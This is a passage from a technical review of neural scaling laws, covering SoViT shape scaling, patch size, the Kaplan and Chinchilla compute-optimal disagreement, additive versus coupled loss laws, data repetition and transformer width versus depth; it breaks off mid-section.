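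An exponent determines how fast an axis should grow but not its starting size. To find the starting sizes, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran a grid sweep of small networks, training all 64 combinations of four widths, four depths and four MLP sizes on 600 million images each. The best shape had width 608, depth 10 and MLP size 928. They made sure it was not on the edge of the grid, since a better shape might then have been just outside. The whole procedure took 115 experiments.

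Like SoViT's rule, EfficientNet's makes each axis grow as a power of compute. But EfficientNet's exponents came from one doubling of a small network's compute, while SoViT's came from sweeps around a network with more than a billion parameters. EfficientNet's rule counts only the compute needed to process one image, so it doesn't cover how long to train.

### One joint step

To enlarge all three axes, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues divide an increase in compute into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, one for each axis. With ten times the compute, each axis gets a factor of $10^{1/3}$ and grows by $10^{s_k/3}$. Starting from the best small network:

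| Axis | Exponent | Growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.22 | 1.18 | 608 | 720 |
| Depth | 0.45 | 1.41 | 10 | 14 |
| MLP size | 0.60 | 1.58 | 928 | 1,471 |

The blocks grow from 26 million to 59 million parameters, a factor of 2.3. At larger sizes the MLPs hold a larger share of the parameters and the factor is about 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give. Since compute per image grows by a similar factor, the rest of the tenfold increase in compute allows about four times as many training images.

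The main text of the paper's final version gives a different wording of the rule, in which each axis grows by its share of the compute increase, without $s_k$, so ten times the compute would multiply every axis by 2.15. The appendix doesn't restate the joint rule, but its details of the sweeps allow a check against SoViT-400m, the largest network the method produced. The small network uses about 15 billion FLOPs per image, counting multiplies and adds separately, or $9 \times 10^{18}$ over 600 million images. SoViT-400m used $9 \times 10^{21}$, a thousand times as much.

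| Growth for a thousandfold increase | Width | Depth | MLP size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1000^{s_k/3}$ | 1,009 | 28 | 3,694 |
| $1000^{1/3}$ | 6,080 | 100 | 9,280 |
| $1000^{s_k}$ | 2,779 | 224 | 58,553 |
| Actual SoViT-400m | 1,152 | 27 | 4,304 |

Only the version with $s_k/3$ comes close. The remaining differences are expected because the published exponents are rounded and the small network may have been optimal at somewhat less compute than training on the full 600 million images took.

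### Why divide by three?

The additive loss doesn't justify this division. In that formula, the best value of each axis depends on $t$ but not on the other axes, so all three should grow by the full $t^{s_k}$ together. As the third row of the table shows, the network would then have about 80 billion parameters, roughly 3,000 times as many as the small one, and a thousandfold increase in compute would cover only a third as many training images.

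The formula goes wrong because it adds up the costs of the axes, when the actual cost per image is closer to a product. An extra block costs more in a wide network than in a narrow one. A toy loss with three identical axes can show the effect:

$$L = x^{-0.5} + y^{-0.5} + z^{-0.5} + \left(\frac{xyz}{t}\right)^{0.5} .$$

The compute per image is $xyz$, so $t/(xyz)$ is the number of images, and the last term is the loss from having too few. If only $x$ varies, its best value grows as $t^{0.5}$, regardless of the fixed values of $y$ and $z$. If all three vary, the best value of each grows as $t^{0.25}$. The star sweep would give the right exponent for each axis varied alone, but the exponent for varying all three together would be half as large.

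Dividing by three would give $t^{0.17}$, which is too cautious here. At 1,000 times the starting compute, the loss falls from 4.0 to 1.86 under that rule, compared with 1.69 at the true optimum. Using the full separate exponents would raise the loss to 6.2. Dividing by three is therefore a sensible safeguard, but there is no reason to expect it to be exact. With unequal axes, the right divisor would also differ for each axis. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call equal shares the simplest choice and acknowledge that a more sophisticated division might work better.

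### How the predicted shapes performed

SoViT-150m, the first network designed with this method, used the same training compute as ViT-B/14, a standard design trained on 4 billion images. It scored 78.5 percent in the 10-shot test, compared with 76.6 percent for ViT-B/14. A third network with SoViT-150m's size but ViT-B/14's proportions scored 77.9 percent, so about 1.3 points of the 1.9-point gain came from choosing a better size and training length, and 0.6 from the new proportions.

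Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then changed one axis of SoViT-150m at a time and retrained it with the same total compute. This is the check on the balance condition described earlier, with training length making up the difference in cost. The 10-shot accuracies, in percent, were:

| Axis changed | 33% smaller | As predicted | 33% larger | 200% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 76.4 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 76.7 |
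| Depth | 76.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| MLP size | 77.1 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

Shrinking any axis lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Width seems close to its best value, since increasing it also lowered accuracy. Depth is less clear, because both deeper networks were slightly better than the predicted one. A gain of 0.3 or 0.4 points could be noise, but it would also fit if dividing by three made depth grow too slowly. MLP size hardly mattered once it was large enough.

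The MLP is about 1.5 times the width in the grid sweep's best network and 3.7 times the width in SoViT-400m, while standard ViTs use a ratio of 4 at every size. *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers* (Kumar, 2025) provides some separate support for small MLPs in small ViTs. Kumar halved the MLP size of ViT-B/16, which removed a third of its parameters. The smaller network ran 38 percent faster and lost no accuracy, reaching 81.25 percent on ImageNet. However, Kumar trained on ImageNet alone, where a large MLP may be more likely to overfit than on the billions of images used for SoViT.

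For the largest test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues matched the training compute of ViT-g/14, a network with over a billion parameters.

| | SoViT-400m | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 428 | 1,011 |
| Images processed in training (billions) | 40 | 16 |
| Training time (thousand TPU core-hours) | 155 | 210 |
| ImageNet after fine-tuning (%) | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet from text descriptions alone (%) | 82.2 | 82.4 |
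| Questions about images, GQA (%) | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Panoptic segmentation (PQ score) | 43.7 | 44.8 |

SoViT-400m matches the larger network on ImageNet with well under half the computation per image. It falls behind on GQA and on panoptic segmentation, which involves labelling every pixel and separating individual objects. On segmentation it barely beat ViT-L/16, a 303-million-parameter network that scored 43.5. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need a different shape. The method optimises whatever error the sweeps measured, which for SoViT-400m was image classification error.

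These results are good evidence that one-axis sweeps, together with a small grid, can find a strong shape for a network trained with a thousand times as much compute as each network in the grid. Like the X3D results, they support the looser version of question (b). The new network differs from ViT-g/14 in shape, but it is also smaller and was trained longer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the shape contributed at that size.

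The evidence for additivity is indirect. The additive loss requires the same exponent $c$ on every axis, and the three separate fits gave similar values, around 0.65. But the toy loss above, which multiplies penalties instead of adding them, would also pass that test. The fits also predicted the error of the star's centre, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had excluded when estimating the constants. But the centre lies on all three arms of the star, so this tests extrapolation along each axis, not how the axes combine. The 64 networks in the grid sweep cover every combination of settings on three axes, so they would allow a direct test, but the paper uses them only to find the best starting shape.

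### Patch size, the axis that stayed fixed

All the SoViT sweeps used patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Patch size affects a ViT much as resolution affects a convolutional network. Halving the side of each patch quadruples the number of tokens. This quadruples most of the computation and multiplies the computation needed to compare tokens with one another by 16, but adds almost no parameters. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues adapted SoViT-400m to handle a range of patch sizes and found that it kept its advantage over several standard ViTs, but they note that another patch size might still have used compute better.

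The best patch size seems to depend on the compute budget. In *Navigating Scaling Laws*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained ViTs of several sizes on 120-pixel images and fitted a separate power law for each patch size. The patch size that gave the lowest error shrank as compute grew. Starting with large patches and switching to smaller ones during training reached the same accuracy with up to 60 percent fewer FLOPs. A rule that fixes patch size while compute grows a thousandfold may therefore leave out a useful axis.

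Researchers disagree about how far shrinking the patches helps. For a network with 5 million parameters, Anagnostidis and colleagues found that 6-pixel patches helped only at extremely high compute and that 4-pixel patches made the results worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, found gains all the way down to single pixels. The results may differ because of how the networks were trained. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained on a larger dataset with a limited budget and then ran a 10-shot test, while Wang and colleagues trained directly on ImageNet with a full modern recipe.

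Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of finer detail from that of extra computation. Quadrupling a ViT's tokens by interpolating between existing ones, which adds computation but no information, raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Getting the same number of tokens from smaller patches raised it by 2.9 points. In the 2015 Inception experiment, by contrast, computation mattered much more than detail, so the Inception result evidently doesn't carry over to every architecture.

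Patch size can also change which other axis is worth scaling. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* compared ways of shrinking a small ViT to the same FLOPs, across five patch sizes. Lowering the resolution generally worked better than shrinking the network. The exception was shrinking the MLP, which worked better than lowering the resolution at the higher of two resolutions but worse at the lower.

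The grid that Wang and colleagues trained gives a more direct test of question (b) than SoViT does, because it crosses patch size with model size. The networks are Adventurers, whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Top-1 accuracy on 128-pixel images, in percent, was:

| Patch size (pixels) | Tiny model | Small model | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
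| 8 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 83.1 |

The gains from larger models and smaller patches overlap, although Wang and colleagues describe the two axes as working "synergistically". Starting from the Tiny network with 16-pixel patches, moving to the largest model size adds 7.2 points of accuracy, and moving to single-pixel patches adds 8.1. If these gains were additive, making both changes would bring accuracy to 87.9 percent, but the actual figure is 83.1. Adding the gains in log error instead reduces the overestimate from 4.8 points to 2.7.

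The prediction improves quickly with a larger starting network. Starting from the Small network gives 83.6 percent, and starting from Base gives 83.2, only 0.1 points too high. Some of this improvement is inevitable, because a larger starting network leaves less to predict. But from Base upwards the gains add almost perfectly, with the step from Base to Large worth 0.7 or 0.8 points at all five patch sizes. A star sweep around the Tiny network would have badly overestimated the value of scaling both axes, which is a good reason to centre the star on a large network, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did.

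## Model size and data: fitted joint curves

Researchers have fitted formulas to whole grids of networks that vary in both model size and training data. Model size here means the number of parameters, which combines width and depth into one axis. These fits are directly relevant to question (b), because a formula that fits the whole grid also describes how the separate gains combine.

### From two curves to one surface

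Rosenfeld and colleagues trained networks at many combinations of parameter count $m$ and number of training examples $n$. With the data fixed, error fell roughly as a power of $m$ and then levelled off. With the network fixed, it did the same as $n$ grew. Both floors depended on the quantity that stayed fixed:

$$\epsilon \approx b(n)\,m^{-\beta(n)} + c_m(n), \qquad \epsilon \approx a(m)\,n^{-\alpha(m)} + c_n(m).$$

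The floor $c_m(n)$ is the error that an unlimited network would reach with $n$ examples, so it must itself fall as a power of $n$ towards some final constant. Replacing the floor with that curve gives

$$\epsilon \approx a(m)\,n^{-\alpha(m)} + b(n)\,m^{-\beta(n)} + c .$$

At this point the data term can still depend on model size, and the model-size term on data. Rosenfeld and colleagues then assumed the simplest case, in which $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constant, which gives the additive model $a n^{-\alpha} + b m^{-\beta} + c$. The levelling-off doesn't require this assumption, and much of the later work on language models is about whether it holds.

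A sum of power laws grows without limit as networks and datasets shrink, but real error stops near the level of random guessing. To allow for this, they passed the sum $s$ through one more function:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\eta^2}} .$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error from guessing, 99.9 percent for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and $\eta$ sets where the transition happens. When $s$ is small, $\hat\epsilon$ is nearly proportional to it, so the gains from a larger network and a larger dataset add. Near the guessing level the curve is flat, so enlarging only the network or only the dataset helps little, and enlarging both can help more than the sum of the separate gains. The formula therefore includes an interaction between the two, mainly when both are very small.

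They fitted it to six image datasets and three language datasets, using 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size per dataset and at most six adjustable constants. The predictions were off by less than 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation below 5 percent. In a harder test on ImageNet, they fitted it only to networks with at most a sixteenth of ResNet-50's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images. Predictions for the larger networks and datasets were off by 4.5 percent on average. The same test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave an average error of 0.5 percent.

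An error of 4.5 percent is good for such a long extrapolation, but too large for choosing between scaling strategies. If a network's top-1 error is 24 percent, the prediction is off by about 1.1 points, while compound scaling's lead on ResNet-50 was 0.7 points. The small networks formed a full grid, so the test doesn't show that one-axis sweeps would have been enough.

Most of these experiments enlarged networks by adding width. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues also varied depth at several fixed widths, and width at several fixed depths. The formula fitted both about equally well. They expected compound scaling to follow the same form, and confirmed this on EfficientNet's published results. But they fitted each way of growing the network separately, so the results don't show whether gains from depth and width add together.

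### One-axis laws in language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, started from two one-axis laws. For a model with $N$ parameters and ample data, and for a large model with a dataset of $D$ tokens, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} .$$

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 percent. To combine the laws, they chose a formula that turns into each of them when the other quantity is unlimited:

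$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D} .$$

Because the exponent $\alpha_D$ applies to the whole sum, the gains from size and data don't simply add. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the two one-axis laws determine every constant in the formula. If the formula is right, the answer to question (b) is yes.

They also fitted the formula to runs that varied both model size and data, which allows a check on the constants from the one-axis laws. For a billion-parameter model and 22 billion tokens, the one-axis constants give a loss of 2.43 and those from the joint fit give 2.37. This 2.6 percent gap is about half the improvement from doubling model size. Much of it probably arises because the model-size sweep used the 22-billion-token dataset as a stand-in for unlimited data. The losses in that sweep were therefore already slightly higher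 because data was limited, and the joint formula counts that increase a second time.

### Two recommendations for the same budget

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens, each seen once, takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, so a fixed compute budget forces a trade-off between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues derived the trade-off from a separate formula that adds one term for model size and one for training steps. They concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, while data grows only as $C^{0.27}$.

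Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule makes the model about 155 times larger and uses 6.5 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 32-fold. They estimated the exponents in three ways:

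| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Find the lowest loss at each level of compute across all training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fix the compute, vary the model size and find the minimum | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fit $L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$ | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Only the last method assumes that the terms add. In the second method, all runs at a given budget use the same compute, so loss is lowest at the point that meets the balance condition, whatever formula the loss follows.

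Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice on a large scale. Developers had come close to scaling model size alone. Four leading models ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, yet all had trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues took one of these, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and used the same amount of compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

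This comparison supports a yes to question (a) for model size and data, but it covers only two models. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. The additive formula is now called the Chinchilla law.

### Why the recommendations differed

Both groups had varied model size and data together, so a lack of joint experiments can't explain their disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate normally falls during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models instead of matching the schedule to the length of each run.

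Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Using over 900 training runs, they reproduced the older result and corrected one thing at a time. They aimed to reproduce an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed per step. The table gives the exponent for model size on two datasets.

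| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The most important corrections concern small models. Leaving out the last layer understates computation by about 10 percent for the largest models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises, was fixed at 1.6 billion tokens. This was too long for small models, which needed extra data just to get past it. With a fixed batch size, small models also trained for only a few hundred steps. Learning-rate decay, the originally suspected cause, made little difference to the exponent.

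Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They attribute much of the gap to leaving vocabulary parameters out of the count while experimenting on small models. Both accounts favour Hoffmann and colleagues' proportions. A joint grid evidently doesn't protect against errors that vary with model size, because the fit includes them in the effect of size.

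Hoffmann and colleagues' additive fit gave a remarkably narrow interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data and disputed the reported intervals. The practical advice seems more secure. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) distorted the parameter counts and found that the main results withstood sizable changes, though systematic errors could still make the best ratio of tokens to parameters vary with compute.

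### Training at one ratio

Many developers took Hoffmann and colleagues' result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and some then fitted new scaling laws using only runs that followed it. The size and data terms are very hard to estimate separately from such runs, because if $D = kN$ and the exponents are equal, the two terms merge into one, $(A + Bk^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, about 0.34 and 0.28, are close enough to cause this problem in practice.

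Kricheli and colleagues compared two ways of choosing runs, using models with 5 to 77 million parameters and five text datasets. In one, every run followed one of 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the other, they crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. They fitted four scaling laws to each set and tested them on the same larger runs. The share of variation explained was:

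| Runs used in the fit | Same runs | Larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratios | 98.5% | 83.7% |
| Grid of model and data sizes | 95.3% | 93.2% |

The fixed-ratio fits matched their own data better but predicted worse. The two kinds of fit also implied very different model sizes. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as $C^{0.36}$ under one fixed-ratio fit and as $C^{0.68}$ under the corresponding grid fit. The grid fit isn't reliable either, because its estimate of $E$ fell to the lower limit of zero.

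The size of the grid's advantage depends on the comparison. Its 97.3 percent win rate comes from comparisons that reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the fitting procedure, so they are far from independent. In a preliminary experiment with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won only 19 of 30 comparisons. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized sets of runs from ten public collections, some with models above a billion parameters, the more varied sets won about half the time. The algebra holds at any size, but the practical benefit at large scale is uncertain.

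Separating the two terms may not require a full grid. Kricheli and colleagues suggest training half the models at a low ratio and half at a much higher one, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. The choice matters more because few studies have many runs. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and found that most of those that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50.

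### Whether the gains add up

Under any additive law, the benefit of a larger model stays the same as data grows, so the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$ is zero. Videau and colleagues tested this directly by estimating the derivative from a public grid of 404 language models. It was non-zero throughout and mostly negative, so increasing size and data together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. In the vision transformers of the previous section, the gains from patch size and model size instead overlapped, so the combined gain was smaller than the sum.

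Model size and data interact only weakly locally. Increasing data tenfold changes the benefit of extra parameters much less than increasing parameters tenfold does. An additive law can therefore fit the middle of a grid well, but its errors grow towards the corners, where a small model has a lot of data or a large one has very little.

The 404 models came from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, who trained about 1,000 models in all, using roughly 3 million GPU hours. Their law, Farseer, makes the data term depend on model size:

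$$L(N,D) = G(N) + B(N)\,D^{-A(N)} .$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues had this form before they made the coefficients constant. The fitted data exponent $A(N)$ falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to about 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. By the published formula, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per character for the small model and 0.06 for the large one. The large model gains more despite its smaller exponent because $B(N)D^{-A(N)}$, the part of the loss that more data can reduce, is larger for it.

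Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent on runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, compared with 2.68 percent for the additive law. Li and colleagues also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, and that a constant ratio of 20 suits only moderate budgets.

Videau and colleagues used a simpler law, which adds one exponent to the additive formula:

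$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k} .$$

Setting $k$ to 1 gives the additive law. When $k$ is below 1, increasing both $N$ and $D$ lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate reductions. For example, let both exponents be 1, $k$ be 0.5, $A = B = 1$ and $E = 0$. The loss is 1.41 when $N = D = 1$, and quadrupling either quantity alone lowers it to 1.12. Quadrupling both lowers it to 0.71, whereas adding the two separate reductions would give 0.82.

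A change of scale can remove this interaction, because subtracting $E$ and raising the result to the power $1/k$ turns the law back into a sum. The equation for the best split of compute is also the same for both laws, but the fitted values of $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. As a result, the recommended tokens per parameter differ by a factor of about 100 at the compute used for the largest models. The coupled law follows the measured trend more closely. Ignoring such an interaction in the fitted formula can therefore lead to the wrong proportions of parameters and data, even though a change of scale could remove it.

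The coupled law cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of Videau and colleagues' tests. Farseer's law did worse than the additive law in many of them, even on Li and colleagues' own runs. Videau and colleagues fitted every law with the same general method, whereas Li and colleagues had fitted theirs in stages, so Farseer's flexibility may make it harder to fit reliably. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separately supports the coupled law. The additive law again fitted poorly at extreme sizes, and the coupled law better predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

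### Predicting joint growth from the edges of a grid

Videau and colleagues also ran a test that closely matches question (b). They kept only the low-compute edges of a grid, which were the smallest models with varying amounts of data and models of varying size with the least data. These runs form an L, much like a star sweep centred on the smallest network. They then predicted the runs with larger models, more data, or both. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the loss, on their own grid of 134 models and on the grid from Li and colleagues.

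| Runs used in the fit | Law | Larger models | More data | Both | Both (Li and colleagues' grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Additive | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 | 2.46 |
| Full grid | Coupled | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2.31 |
| Edges only | Additive | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 | 9.82 |
| Edges only | Coupled | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.51 |

When fitted to the edge runs, the additive law predicts the large runs with an error of 14.6 percent. Under Kaplan and colleagues' one-axis law, an error of that size equals the effect of between two and three doublings of model size. The coupled law's error is only 1.15 percent, even though each large run took about 15 times as much compute as all the edge runs combined.

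One-axis sweeps can reveal the coupling because it changes the shape of each curve. Under the additive law, the curve for enlarging the model at fixed data is a power law plus a constant. Under the coupled law, the curve bends differently as the data term begins to dominate, and the fit can estimate $k$ from that bend. This works only if the formula is right, which one-axis sweeps alone can't establish. Videau and colleagues chose their formula after examining a full grid, although Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar formula in 2020.

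The test is also small, with only three runs behind the "both" columns for one grid and seven for the other. It is not purely one-axis either, because each edge is a band several runs thick, and the learning rate and batch size came from an earlier rule that accounts for both model size and data. A developer without such a rule would face the tuning problems that misled Kaplan and colleagues. Still, this is the best evidence so far that nearly separate sweeps can predict a jointly scaled model's loss, not just the right proportions.

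### Repeated data

The laws above mostly describe models that see each token once. When text is scarce, developers train on the same data several times, and the number of passes becomes a further axis. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace $D$ in the additive law with an effective amount of data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the formula as

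$$\hat D = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. Early repeats count almost as much as new text, but however many passes follow, $\hat D$ never exceeds $U(1+R^*)$. Sengupta and colleagues summarise the finding as stable value for up to about 4 passes and no further gain after about 16.

The limit also depends on the size of the dataset, so a single constant $R^*$ can't describe it. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found, in a mathematical analysis of linear regression and in language-model experiments, that extra passes remain useful for longer when the dataset is larger.

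Model size and unique data also interact. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss gap between smaller datasets and one of 400 million tokens widened as models grew, whereas the additive law predicts a constant gap. The paper proposes a coupled law that describes the data better with the same number of constants, five. Bryant's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the additive law can't represent overfitting and predicts that loss grows without limit as unique data shrinks. Bryant's alternative levels off at the loss of an untrained guess, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula did. It gave the lowest extrapolation error on all five published language-model grids in the comparison.

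Extra passes can also make a model worse, which the effective-data formula doesn't allow for. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They added a penalty for overfitting to the additive law, in its simplest form

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U} .$$

The penalty grows with the number of passes and with model size relative to unique data. A more detailed version, with four constants, fitted better. To test the laws, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each one recommended for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, the results were as follows (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better):

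| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with repeats counted as new data | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty, detailed version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The winning model was more than twice as large as any used to fit the law, so the law held beyond its original range. But the strength of the penalty depends on the training settings. Using ten times the standard weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent.

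One-axis sweeps can be misleading. Under the penalty law, an extra pass over the data can lower the loss of a small model but raise the loss of a large one, and measuring loss on a different scale does not remove this reversal. A developer who tested extra passes on a small model, and larger models with a single pass, could see gains in both tests and still get a worse model by combining the two changes.

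## Width against depth in transformers

The laws for parameters and data treat all parameters alike, whether they come from a wider network or a deeper one. But a developer with a fixed number of parameters still has to choose a shape. A standard transformer with width $w$ and $d$ layers has about $12dw^2$ parameters, not counting its vocabulary, so halving the width and quadrupling the depth leaves the total unchanged. (A layer here means a whole block, with its attention layer and its MLP.)

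### Early results on shape

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that shape made little difference to a language model's loss at a fixed parameter count. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best ratio of width to depth in those experiments was about 100, but a wide range of ratios did nearly as well. Many developers have kept the ratio near 100 since.

Yoav Levine and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same year by comparing what transformers of different shapes can represent. They used separation rank, which measures how strongly a function links two groups of its inputs. They predicted that depth is especially useful only up to a limit set by width, and that the best depth for large models grows as the logarithm of width. If depth is proportional to that logarithm, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 calls for only a third more layers.

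Later work offers an explanation for why shape mattered so little to Kaplan and colleagues. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write a language model's loss as a sum of separate terms for width, depth and data:

$$L = \frac{c_w}{w} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + L_0 .$$

With the parameter count fixed, the balance condition gives a best ratio of $w/d = c_w/(2c_d)$. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' models and got about 64. They estimate that any ratio between about 20 and 180 increases the part of the loss above $L_0$ by less than 5 percent. Width and depth reduce different parts of the loss in this formula, but moderate changes in their ratio have little effect. At an extreme ratio such as 4, however, the width and depth terms together would be 73 percent larger than at 64.

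### Gemstones: advice that depends on the checkpoints

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (*Gemstones*, 2025) trained 22 language models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens and released more than 4,000 checkpoints.

Deeper models had lower loss for the same FLOPs. Among three models with about a billion parameters, average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose as depth increased from 8 to 18 to 36 layers. But wider models did better for the same GPU hours, as wider convolutional networks did. That result depends on the training software, which split each layer across several processors. McLeish and colleagues note that placing different layers on different processors might change it.

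They also estimated the exponent relating model size to compute by applying versions of two of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods to different subsets of their own checkpoints.

| Checkpoints used | Exponent from lowest-loss models | Exponent from additive law |
|---|---|---|
| All from the main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| First 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
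| Separate runs at half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.46 makes the model 24 times larger, and one of 0.80 makes it about 250 times larger. Halving the learning rate had little effect on the exponent. The runs with the halved rate lasted 100 billion tokens, so the fair comparison is between exponents of 0.50 and 0.51. The choice of models had a larger effect. When McLeish and colleagues kept only five models similar to five of Hoffmann and colleagues', the exponent from the additive law fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Fitting the same law to only the matching five models in Hoffmann and colleagues' data raised the exponent there from 0.51 to 0.61.

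These exponents concern total size, so they don't determine how to divide it between width and depth. But varying the shape is one reason they are unstable. Some shapes don't have the lowest loss at any level of compute, which leaves few models on the frontier to fit.

### Can extra layers raise the loss?

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim argue that beyond a critical depth, extra layers make a transformer worse even though they add parameters. They trained 30 networks with up to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a 64-layer network had a higher loss (2.417 nats) than a 32-layer one (2.298 nats).

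This comparison doesn't isolate depth. The 64-layer network was also narrower, at 2,816 channels against 4,096, and it had 7 percent fewer parameters and used 10 percent less training compute. Even if extra layers always help, a deep network can lose to a shallow one when it has to give up too much width. The evidence that extra layers do harm at a fixed width comes from networks 512 channels wide:

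| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.945 | 3.793 | 3.543 | 3.473 | 3.435 | 3.468 | 3.441 |

Going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss by 0.033. Liu and Gore's formula doesn't allow this, because extra layers shrink the depth term and leave the width term unchanged, so they must lower the loss by the same amount at every width. If going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss of a narrow network but lowered the loss of a wide one, the effect of depth would change sign with width. A sum of one term that falls with width and another that falls with depth can't express this crossover interaction.

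A rise at a single width doesn't establish such an interaction, since the depth term might fall and then rise in the same way at every width. Fahim and Karim build the interaction into their formula by adding a penalty to a law for parameters and data:

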